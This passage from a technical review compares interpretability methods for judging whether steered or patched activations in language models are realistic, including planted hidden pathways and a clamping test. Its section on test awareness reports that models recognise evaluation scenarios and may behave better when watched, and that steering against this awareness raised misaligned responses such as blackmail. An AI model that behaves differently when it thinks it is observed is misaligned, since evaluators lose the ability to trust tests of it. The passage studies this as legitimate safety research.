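Finlayson and colleagues also found that the difference fades after several more layers, where synthetic activations changed length at nearly the same rate as natural ones. They interpret this as error correction, in which a disturbed activation tends to drift into one of the basins that natural activations occupy. A basin is a region where the layers bring nearby activations closer together. A boundary where the layers push activations apart usually separates two natural activations, while two synthetic activations typically share a basin. The height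 of this boundary distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with AUROCs between 0.938 and 0.996.

If this account is right, a distance measured at the intervention site can overstate the effect of an edit that stays inside a basin, because later layers will shrink the edit. A slightly longer edit that crosses a boundary could have a large effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues steered a single activation, at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", into the basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the unsteered activations at later tokens also fell in the refusal basin.

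They tested the idea more systematically by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing a strength for each activation that would place it at the bottom of the neighboring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, 6.6% of predictions were non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength, and 77.9% were Chinese, compared with 74.8%. Choosing the best strength for each token with hindsight gave 3.9% and 82.4%. The basins were therefore useful for choosing a strength, but using them achieved just over a third of the reduction in non-Chinese predictions that was possible with hindsight.

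The change in length depends on how the model processes an activation, so measuring it could complement a nearest-neighbor score. However, the AUROCs are for activations that are synthetic in every coordinate. A modest edit to a natural activation leaves much more of it intact and is probably harder to detect.

### Following the curve of natural activations

Steering normally moves an activation along a straight line, which can pass through regions with no natural activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in weekday order. If they were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 22% of the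 way from the center to the circle.

Manifold steering follows the loop instead. Wurgaft and colleagues first reduce the activations to 64 coordinates with PCA, then average the activations for each answer and fit a smooth curve through the averages. They steer by replacing the model's activation with successive points on this curve. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changes to Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along a straight line, probability tends to jump between days that aren't neighbors, and unrelated words sometimes become more likely than any day.

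They used the same approach for months, letters and ages. To compare the two kinds of path, they fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs were from it. A lower total means more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

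The straight lines strayed 2.8 times as far on average. But these numbers describe outputs, and natural outputs don't guarantee natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues examined the connection by searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found matched the fitted curve better than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. For ages the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24, so many of the activations that produced natural-looking outputs were some distance from the curve.

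The method requires a concept whose values have a known arrangement, such as the order of the days. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on abstract behaviors like refusal or sycophancy, on answers longer than a token, or on intermediate steps of a computation, which are often what researchers who patch activations to study a mechanism care about. The curve also passes through averages, so its points lack the variation of individual activations and may get suspiciously good distance scores, as mean ablation does.

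### Repairing activations with a generative model

Luo and colleagues take a more general approach that requires no knowledge of the concept. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it receives a mixture of a real activation $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

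$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

and learns which direction leads back to the real activation.

To repair a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal amount of noise ($t = 0.5$) and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise is meant to hide the unnatural details but leave the broad meaning recognizable, so that the model can fill in natural ones. More noise allows a more thorough repair but loses more of the original activation, including the effect of steering.

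The diffusion model generated 50,000 activations from pure noise, which were compared with real ones using the Fréchet distance. For the largest model trained on Llama 1B, the distance was 0.53, versus 1.99 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions and 0.22 between two samples of real activations. On Llama 8B, the diffusion model had a smaller advantage over the autoencoder, with distances of 5.93 and 6.91, and real samples were 2.60 apart.

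The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a low distance doesn't establish that the generated activations are nearly indistinguishable from real ones, as Luo and colleagues describe them. The Gaussian activations of Finlayson and colleagues would also do very well on it, because they match the means and covariances of natural ones. A test of how the model uses the activations is more informative. When Luo and colleagues added noise to real activations of Llama 8B, repaired them and put them back, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for autoencoder reconstructions.

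The repair also improved steering. In tests with sentiment, autoencoder features and personas, a language model graded the text as more fluent with the repair than without it at the same strength of the intended effect. With the "evil" persona, repaired activations at a steering strength of 3.0 produced text as fluent as unrepaired ones did at 2.0, but both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

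The diffusion model handles each token separately, so it could produce an activation that is natural by itself but doesn't fit the activations at earlier tokens. Patching can cause the same mismatch. The model also receives only the noisy version of the activation, and Luo and colleagues suggest that access to the clean version might reduce the loss of information. They mention that the diffusion model's own error could flag unusual activations. This would be a direct alternative to the nearest-neighbor score, and it would be valuable to compare the two on patched and steered activations.

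### Training patches to resemble natural activations

Grant and colleagues address the problem when the patch is being learned. In DAS, a researcher has a hypothesis about which variables a model tracks, so it is clear what values a patched activation should represent. They collect natural activations that represent the same values and average them to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$, which they call a counterfactual latent vector. Training then penalizes the distance between the patched activation $\hat{h}$ and this target:

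$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h}\rVert_2\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert_2}$$

The first term penalizes distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight sets how much this penalty counts relative to producing the predicted answer. With the seven-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of patches that produced the predicted answer.

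Grant and colleagues also tried a version that applies only to the directions that carry the variables, and used it without any reward for correct answers. They tested it on a small network that sorted artificial vectors into ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while accuracy was about the same, at 99.7% and 99.9%. This metric compares whole distributions, so the low value also suggests that the patched vectors hadn't collapsed onto their average targets.

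Learned patches seemed to generalize better when they kept activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained the patches on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the earth mover's distance was associated with a drop of 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation. However, the runs used three different training objectives, which may also have affected accuracy in ways other than through distance.

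The penalty depends on having natural examples with the right combination of values. Exact matches were rare in the language model's task because it involved continuous quantities, so Grant and colleagues had to generate additional token sequences. The penalty also depends on the hypothesis about the model's variables, because a wrong hypothesis gives the wrong targets. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller distances lower the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

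### Steering against test awareness

Developers test new models for dangerous behavior in invented scenarios, but a model that recognizes a scenario as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Steering might prevent this if a vector can suppress the recognition without changing anything else, so developers have a practical reason to care whether steered activations are realistic.

The problem has already affected what developers publish in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. Willison quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic explains why it left out the full results of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for crimes. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in similar real situations. In the card for the later Claude Sonnet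 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered it using sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and vectors from contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional. Steering made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives that rate as 0% without steering and 8% with it. Mishra and colleagues add that the 8% came from one trial with a particular vector. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic later looked for unspoken test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos and studied the effect of suppressing it.

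*Balancing Rigor and Utility* calls the 8% figure more realistic. That would be true if steering put the model in the state a real scenario would have produced. But the vector might also have weakened the model's caution directly, since it probably encodes more than the difference between real and fictional scenarios. Or the disturbance itself might have made the model less reliable, as strong steering often does. The increase in misaligned responses fits all three explanations.

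Researchers usually try to rule out general disturbance as the cause of a steering effect by also steering with unrelated vectors of the same length. Suppose the rate of misaligned responses were 0% without steering, 8% with the test-awareness vector and 6% with unrelated vectors. Most of the increase would then be unrelated to test awareness. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5 in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to a summary by gentic.news, the replication undermines the use of unrelated vectors as a neutral control. If so, researchers need to test many such vectors and report the whole range of results, because a single one could exaggerate or hide the test-awareness vector's specific effect.

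The effect also seems to differ between models, so a finding about one model can't replace a test of another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) identified directions related to test awareness in several open models and steered along them both ways. Awareness significantly influenced safety behavior, but its influence varied by model.

A nearest-neighbor score could help distinguish a realistic state from a disturbed one, but the right reference set is hard to find. The claim concerns real situations in which a model could, for example, blackmail someone, and hardly any natural activations from such situations exist. Ordinary conversations are a poor substitute because the scenario's subject would make its activations look unusual even without steering. One compromise is to start with requests that occur both in tests and in real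 use, such as coding tasks. For these, a researcher can measure whether steering brings test activations closer to real ones, and at what strength it starts to push them away from both real and unsteered test activations. Using the same strength in the blackmail scenario is still an extrapolation, but a strength that already fails on coding tasks is hard to justify there.

Another way to check the method is to use a model whose behavior outside tests is known, as it was not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to recognize evaluations and to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it is being evaluated. Steering made it act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. But the researchers had trained the type-hint habit into the model themselves, and a vector that switches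 it off may not work as well on caution that a model acquired in ordinary training.

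## Whether a low score shows that the model used its own mechanism

A patched activation can lie close to natural ones and still change the model's answer through a computation the model never performs on natural inputs. A high score can also come from a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model. To explain how a model works, a researcher therefore needs to know what happens after the intervention site, as well as how unusual the patched activation is.

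### When a departure does harm

Grant and colleagues begin with changes that later layers ignore. Let $\psi$ stand for everything the model computes from the intervention site onward, and let $X$ be a set of activations. They define the behavioral null-space as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X\}$$

Adding a vector from this set can make an activation very unusual without changing the output. Such a change does not undermine a claim about which information determines the answer.

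The same departure can undermine a narrower claim. Suppose a later unit subtracts one coordinate from another. Adding 5 to both coordinates leaves the difference unchanged, so a claim about the unit's output still holds. But each coordinate's contribution has changed by 5, so a claim about how much each one contributes no longer holds. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim, and that no single list of harmless departures works for every claim.

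Claims about control require less evidence. An engineer who wants steering to suppress refusals needs to know only that it does so reliably. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) consider the more common claim that the model's own mechanism uses the patched activation. They count an intervention as pernicious for this claim if the resulting answer depends on later computation that doesn't occur in natural runs with the same answer.

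### Two patches at the same distance

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a network small enough to check by hand. Its activations have four coordinates, which feed three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each class B activation to turn it into class A.

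| Activation | Coordinates | Units $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum | Distance to nearest natural activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | – |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | – |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.866 |

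Both patches change the answer to class A. Patched B2 does so through $u_1$ and produces exactly the same unit activity as A1. Patched B1 does so through $u_3$, which is inactive for all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both patches as successes.

The nearest-neighbor score can't separate the two patches either, because both patched activations are 0.866 from their nearest natural neighbor. Scaling the vectors to length one doesn't help, since both scores become 0.63.

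Grant and colleagues point out that the changed answer disappears if we project the patched activation onto the region between A1 and A2. They take this as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused the change. But both patched activations project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero, so the projection removes the changed answer for the good patch as well as the bad one. That point is the average of A1 and A2, yet the network doesn't classify it as class A. Holding $u_3$ at zero, its only natural value, works better because it reverses the answer for patched B1 without changing the answer for patched B2.

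A hidden pathway can also cause problems only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number supplied by the context. Patched B1 gives answer A when this number is below 0.75 and answer C when it is higher. Natural activations don't produce C until the number exceeds 1.25. Tests that used only values below 0.75 would find nothing wrong with the patch. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, though they acknowledge that nobody can test them all.

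### The dispute over dormant directions

The argument over hidden pathways in language models began with Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied patches along a single direction $v$ of length one:

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

Such a patch works only if $v$ takes different values on the two inputs and changing it affects the output. These two properties don't show that the model uses $v$ to carry the information, because they can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part is disconnected, meaning that it varies between inputs but no later computation uses it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but stays constant on natural inputs. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected part to change the dormant part, which can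 then change the output.

In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the information. If we patch the third coordinate from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, the activation becomes $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output is 5. If we instead patch along an equal mixture of the first two coordinates, the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is still 5.

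Natural activations in this network are all multiples of (1, 0, 1). The patch through the dormant coordinate lands 2.4 from the closest of them, and the patch through the coordinate that carries the information lands 2.8 away, so the wrong patch gets the lower score. After scaling activations to length one, the distances are 0.70 and 0.58, and the right patch gets the lower score. The ranking depends on whether the formula includes this scaling, although the mechanisms are the same in both cases.

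Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 small. They used sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name. In this example, the model usually continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a direction that represents which name came first, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed.

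In one search, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the preference. Without the disconnected part of the direction, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation removed −8%, meaning the preference grew slightly. They ran the same search on the activation that the model passes from layer to layer. Patching along the direction learned there removed 140.7% of the preference, and still removed 127.5% without the part that has no effect on the relevant later components. They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and that the second direction was a faithful description of the model.

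They expect such illusions to be common. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but its output has only 768 coordinates, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the model's answers about facts, but the changes disappeared when they removed the disconnected parts of those directions.

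Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, some of which later weights will map to zero, so a correct description of how a network represents something can include a disconnected part.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it rejects the third coordinate in the example above. What remains of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. This figure depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the vector to length one would make the loss larger, but it restores the full effect. The test still fails in this network because the dormant patch passes too. The output is a single number, so what remains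 of every direction that affects it is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The example can't show whether the test works on an MLP whose output has hundreds of coordinates.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as 85%. The preference measure can also exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure is about 50% although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure on the grounds that several components contribute to the answer, so three with effects this large would together change it. For the experiments on facts, Wu and colleagues object that the search used one pair of facts for both training and testing, so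 the direction could have memorized the answer.

The result for the whole MLP doesn't depend on the disputed test. If the MLP normally carried the names' order to later layers, replacing its entire activation should have weakened the preference. Makelov and colleagues mention that the MLP could instead carry two opposing signals that normally cancel, but they find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

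More recent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond their examples. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that learned patches, applied to unmodified models on natural tasks, can have effects that the network doesn't produce on its own. Most of these effects pass through attention, the part of a layer that moves information between token positions.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

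In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism, so we can't test whether a detector catches them. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The two tasks use pairs of prompts that differ in one variable. In one, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the other, it continues phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention succeeds if it makes the model give the answer that belongs to the other prompt. The margin is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers.

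Each pathway consists of 24 added units in a layer after the intervention site. A unit measures the input to that layer's MLP along a direction $u$ and computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{prompts}} (u \cdot \tilde{x}) + \delta$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the MLP's input and $\delta$ is a small safety margin. The threshold $b$ is higher than any value on the benchmark prompts, so the unit stays silent on all of them and the model's answers don't change. For example, if the highest natural value is 2.0 and the safety margin is 0.2, the unit becomes active above 2.2. If one natural standard deviation is 0.5, an intervention that pushes the value to 2.7 changes the answer margin by about 3.

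Half of the units respond to directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so exaggerating an ordinary change can activate them. The others respond to directions with little natural variation. Some units push toward the answer that normally goes with their direction, so an intervention that activates them appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

There are four types of pathway, which affect the output in different ways:

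- Silent pathways use new units that push directly toward an answer.
- Hijack pathways add their signal to one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the signal over 64 such neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. The interventions included full patches, mean-difference patches at up to five times normal strength, and several versions of DAS. They then compared each margin when the planted pathways were on and when they were off. If a successful intervention no longer produces its answer when the pathways are off, it is a wrong-mechanism success.

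### Why the score does worse on successful interventions

The distance to the nearest natural neighbor was a poor guide to which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism, meaning that the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin. Its AUROC for finding them was between 0.20 and 0.62, and it was below 0.5 in 25 of the 32 combinations of model, task and pathway type. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.84 when failed interventions were included, but researchers are usually interested only in the successful ones, because failed interventions support no claim about the mechanism.

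The table shows AUROCs for the gender task. The last two columns are for tests that use activity from later layers, with and without first projecting it toward natural examples.

| Model and pathway | Nearest neighbor, all interventions | Nearest neighbor, successes | Clamping, successes | Projection and clamping, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, silent | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
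| Pythia-1.4B, silent | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B, silent | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, silent | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small, in-range | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, in-range | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, in-range | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in-range | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Liu and Chen suggest a selection effect. The model's own mechanism often needs a large change to flip the answer, but a hidden pathway can add enough to the margin for a small change to flip it. Looking only at successes excludes the many small changes that failed, so a disproportionate share of the remaining small changes are ones that a hidden pathway helped.

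Suppose six interventions fail at a distance of 1 from natural activations, two succeed through a planted pathway at a distance of 4, and two succeed through the model's own mechanism at a distance of 7. Each pathway case has a larger distance than six of the other eight interventions, so the AUROC for using distance to detect pathway cases is 0.75. If the six failures are excluded, the same distances give an AUROC of 0, because both pathway cases have smaller distances than the two that used the model's own mechanism.

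The explanation is plausible, but Liu and Chen didn't isolate it. Their two comparisons also define a positive case slightly differently, so selection may not account for the whole drop. A more direct test would compare successes that used the right mechanism with successes that used the wrong one, after changes of equal size.

Reversing the score wouldn't make it a good detector, because it ranks the cases in different directions for different models. On the verb task with distributed pathways, the AUROC was 0.62 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mahalanobis distance was no more consistent, with values from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes. This is a problem for Nadaf's library, which relies on that distance.

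A distance score also flags harmless changes. Liu and Chen tested this on a small artificial network with ten classes by moving activations in directions that don't affect later computation. At the threshold that flagged 90% of pernicious changes, the nearest-neighbor score flagged 94.8% of these harmless ones. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 99.6% of the harmless changes, and local PCA flagged 93.2%.

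A test proposed by Grant and colleagues did much better here, flagging only 4.0%. It projects the patched activation onto the local pattern of natural ones, takes the part the projection removed, and adds it to other natural activations. If their outputs don't change, the test classifies the departure as harmless. In the language models, its AUROCs among successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. One likely difficulty is that the removed part may activate a hidden pathway only when combined with the activation it came from.

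### Clamping later layers to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose a test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), that checks later layers for the consequences of an intervention. Researchers can use it without knowing where the hidden pathways are.

1. Run natural prompts through the model. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token position, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
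2. Run the intervention, and record the answer and its margin.
3. Run the same intervention again, but force every later neuron into its natural range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, and divide the loss by the typical natural margin.

In symbols, if $m$ is the margin after the intervention, $m_{\text{clamped}}$ the margin after clamping, and $m_{\text{nat}}$ the median size of a natural margin, then

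$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{m_{\text{nat}}}$$

If the intervention produces a margin of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical natural margin is 3, HPC is 1. If clamping changes nothing, HPC is 0, even if the patched activation was very unusual. In the four-coordinate example, clamping removes the activity of $u_3$ for patched B1 and leaves patched B2 unchanged.

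For silent, hijack and distributed pathways, HPC's AUROC among successful interventions was between 0.82 and 1.00. A version that clamped only normally inactive neurons scored between 0.51 and 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, because those pathways work through neurons that natural inputs also use. Measuring how unusual the later activity was, without clamping it, gave AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.94. Unusual activity doesn't always affect the answer, and clamping tests whether it does.

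These three pathway types favor the test because they push individual neurons outside their natural ranges, which is what the test is designed to detect. For silent pathways, clamping is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the correct label was defined. Liu and Chen therefore treat those results as a sanity check.

In-range pathways are harder to detect because no single neuron leaves its range, so clamping has little to correct. The AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2, it was 0.94 for the verb task but 0.54 for the gender task. Liu and Chen tried to detect unnatural combinations by first projecting each layer's activity onto the local pattern of its 30 nearest natural examples. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen. On the gender task in Qwen, it was only 0.48, and no detector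 was reliably better than chance.

Clamping is also an intervention, and later layers may compensate for it. An earlier part of the model might appear unnecessary because another part takes over, or more important than it is because clamping disturbs later computation. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token position, so it would miss a pathway through attention, where *Whose Effect Is It?* found most of the effects that the network doesn't itself produce.

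### What optimized patches find

Optimized patches are especially likely to use hidden pathways, because the optimization rewards the right answer however the model arrives at it. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. Even with directions learned before the pathways were in place, 31% to 77% of successes came mainly from the pathways when the swap was exaggerated by up to four times.

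Results on the verb task were more mixed. Hidden pathways dominated at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal. DAS apparently uses a hidden pathway when that pathway produces the answer more easily than the model's own computation does.

They also prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. If no other directions carried it, DAS should have failed. On the gender task, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, and most of these successes used a planted pathway. Good accuracy from DAS is therefore weak evidence that the direction it found belongs to the model's natural mechanism.

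In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced the problem by adding a penalty during training for unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task, ordinary DAS succeeded in 94% to 98% of cases with these three pathway types, and almost all the successes used planted pathways. With the penalty, DAS succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases, and the planted pathways dominated in fewer than 5% of successes. The penalty differs from one on distance at the intervention site because it depends on what the model computes from the patched activation.

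When DAS had no access to the natural directions, the penalty couldn't make up for them, and at least 92% of the remaining gender-task successes still came mainly from the planted pathways. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only in GPT-2, at one site for each task, and it hasn't been shown to work in larger models. Like any score used as a training target, the penalty might also favor pathways it doesn't measure.

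### Models without planted pathways

Testing a detector on a planted pathway shows whether it works, but not how often models have such pathways naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to unmodified models and counted the successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had an HPC above 1. Distance at the site correlated weakly with HPC, with average correlations between −0.15 and 0.21.

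They also tested DAS after excluding the direction that ordinary DAS had found and only one main direction of natural variation. In Pythia-6.9B, this produced 2,232 successes on three tasks, none with an HPC above 1. These successes probably came from natural information spread over several directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect, so success after removing part of a representation is not enough to demonstrate an illusion.

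In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1 under the same restriction, all at the final token. These successes used neurons that are active on natural inputs but pushed them outside their usual ranges. Their local-PCA distances at the site were 2.5 to 7 times those of full patches, so a distance score might have flagged them too. But full patches are an easy comparison because they copy natural activations. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway.

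The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. Liu and Chen applied the same limit to wrong-mechanism successes from planted pathways. It flagged 80% to 94% of the successes from the three easier types of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. An unmodified model could therefore rely heavily on unnatural combinations of ordinary neuron values and still pass.

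The choice of natural data is another limitation. Liu and Chen estimated each neuron's natural range from the same templated prompts that they used for the interventions. A value outside that range might be common in poetry, computer code or long conversations, and HPC would then flag a computation that the model uses on other inputs. The planted pathways have a similar limitation, since they are guaranteed to be inactive only on the benchmark prompts.

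Individual results also varied between machines. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC fell by 0.21. The broad pattern held across many configurations and random seeds, but a small difference between detectors on a single configuration is weak evidence that one is better.

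### Natural activations in unnatural combinations

A full patch copies a natural activation, so its score is low or even zero, but natural inputs may never produce that activation together with the ones around it.

Suppose two components, A and B, each produce a single number, and B always copies A on natural inputs. The natural states include (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a researcher starts from (0, 0) and patches B with a value of 1 from another run, the result is (0, 1), which no natural input produces. A score computed from B alone would be zero, because B equals 1 on some natural inputs. A score computed from both numbers would be above zero, because (0, 1) is 0.71 from the closest point where A and B agree.

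The same problem affects estimates of a component's importance. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compare patching a component's corrupted activation into a clean run with patching its clean activation into a corrupted run. Both patches would have the same effect if the component contributed the same amount in every context.

Suppose the model outputs 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run, and 1 after either kind of patch. Corrupting the component in the clean run lowers the output by 3, but restoring it in the corrupted run raises the output by only 1. The difference of 2 is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Both patches used natural activations, so both could have a nearest-neighbor score of zero.

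Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this interaction depends on how far the patch moves the component, how much the rest of the model differs between the two runs, and how nonlinear the later computation is. It vanishes if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. The interaction depends on the distance between the clean and corrupted activations, not the distance between the patched activation and its nearest natural neighbor.

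An interaction means that an effect measured in one context may not hold in another. In GPT-2 medium, on the task with Mary and John, the attention head rankings from the two kinds of patch had a rank correlation of only 0.15. An interaction doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway, because components can also depend on each other naturally, for example when one takes over after another fails.

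Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one component at a time can miss such interactions. In the example where B copies A, suppose their values $a$ and $b$ both start at 0. Patching A lets B recompute, so $a = b$. Patching B leaves $a = 0$. In both cases $a(b-a)$ is zero, so adding any multiple of it to a theory of how the output depends on A and B doesn't change the theory's predictions for these experiments. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ together would distinguish the two theories, because $a(b-a)$ is then $-1$.

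For idealized components with linear connections, patching one component at a time leaves part of the class of theories that are polynomials of degree three or less undetermined: 30.0% of its dimensions with two components and 71.4% with five. In real models, this method gave some evidence about every theory in the class, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of 185 runs with GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching both components together made the interaction predicted from the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one at a time.

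Patching two components at once can produce even less natural combinations, so it needs its own realism check. One option is to concatenate their activations and score the result, but thousands of matching coordinates can hide a mismatch. Another is to score activations in later layers, though the disturbance may be smaller by then.

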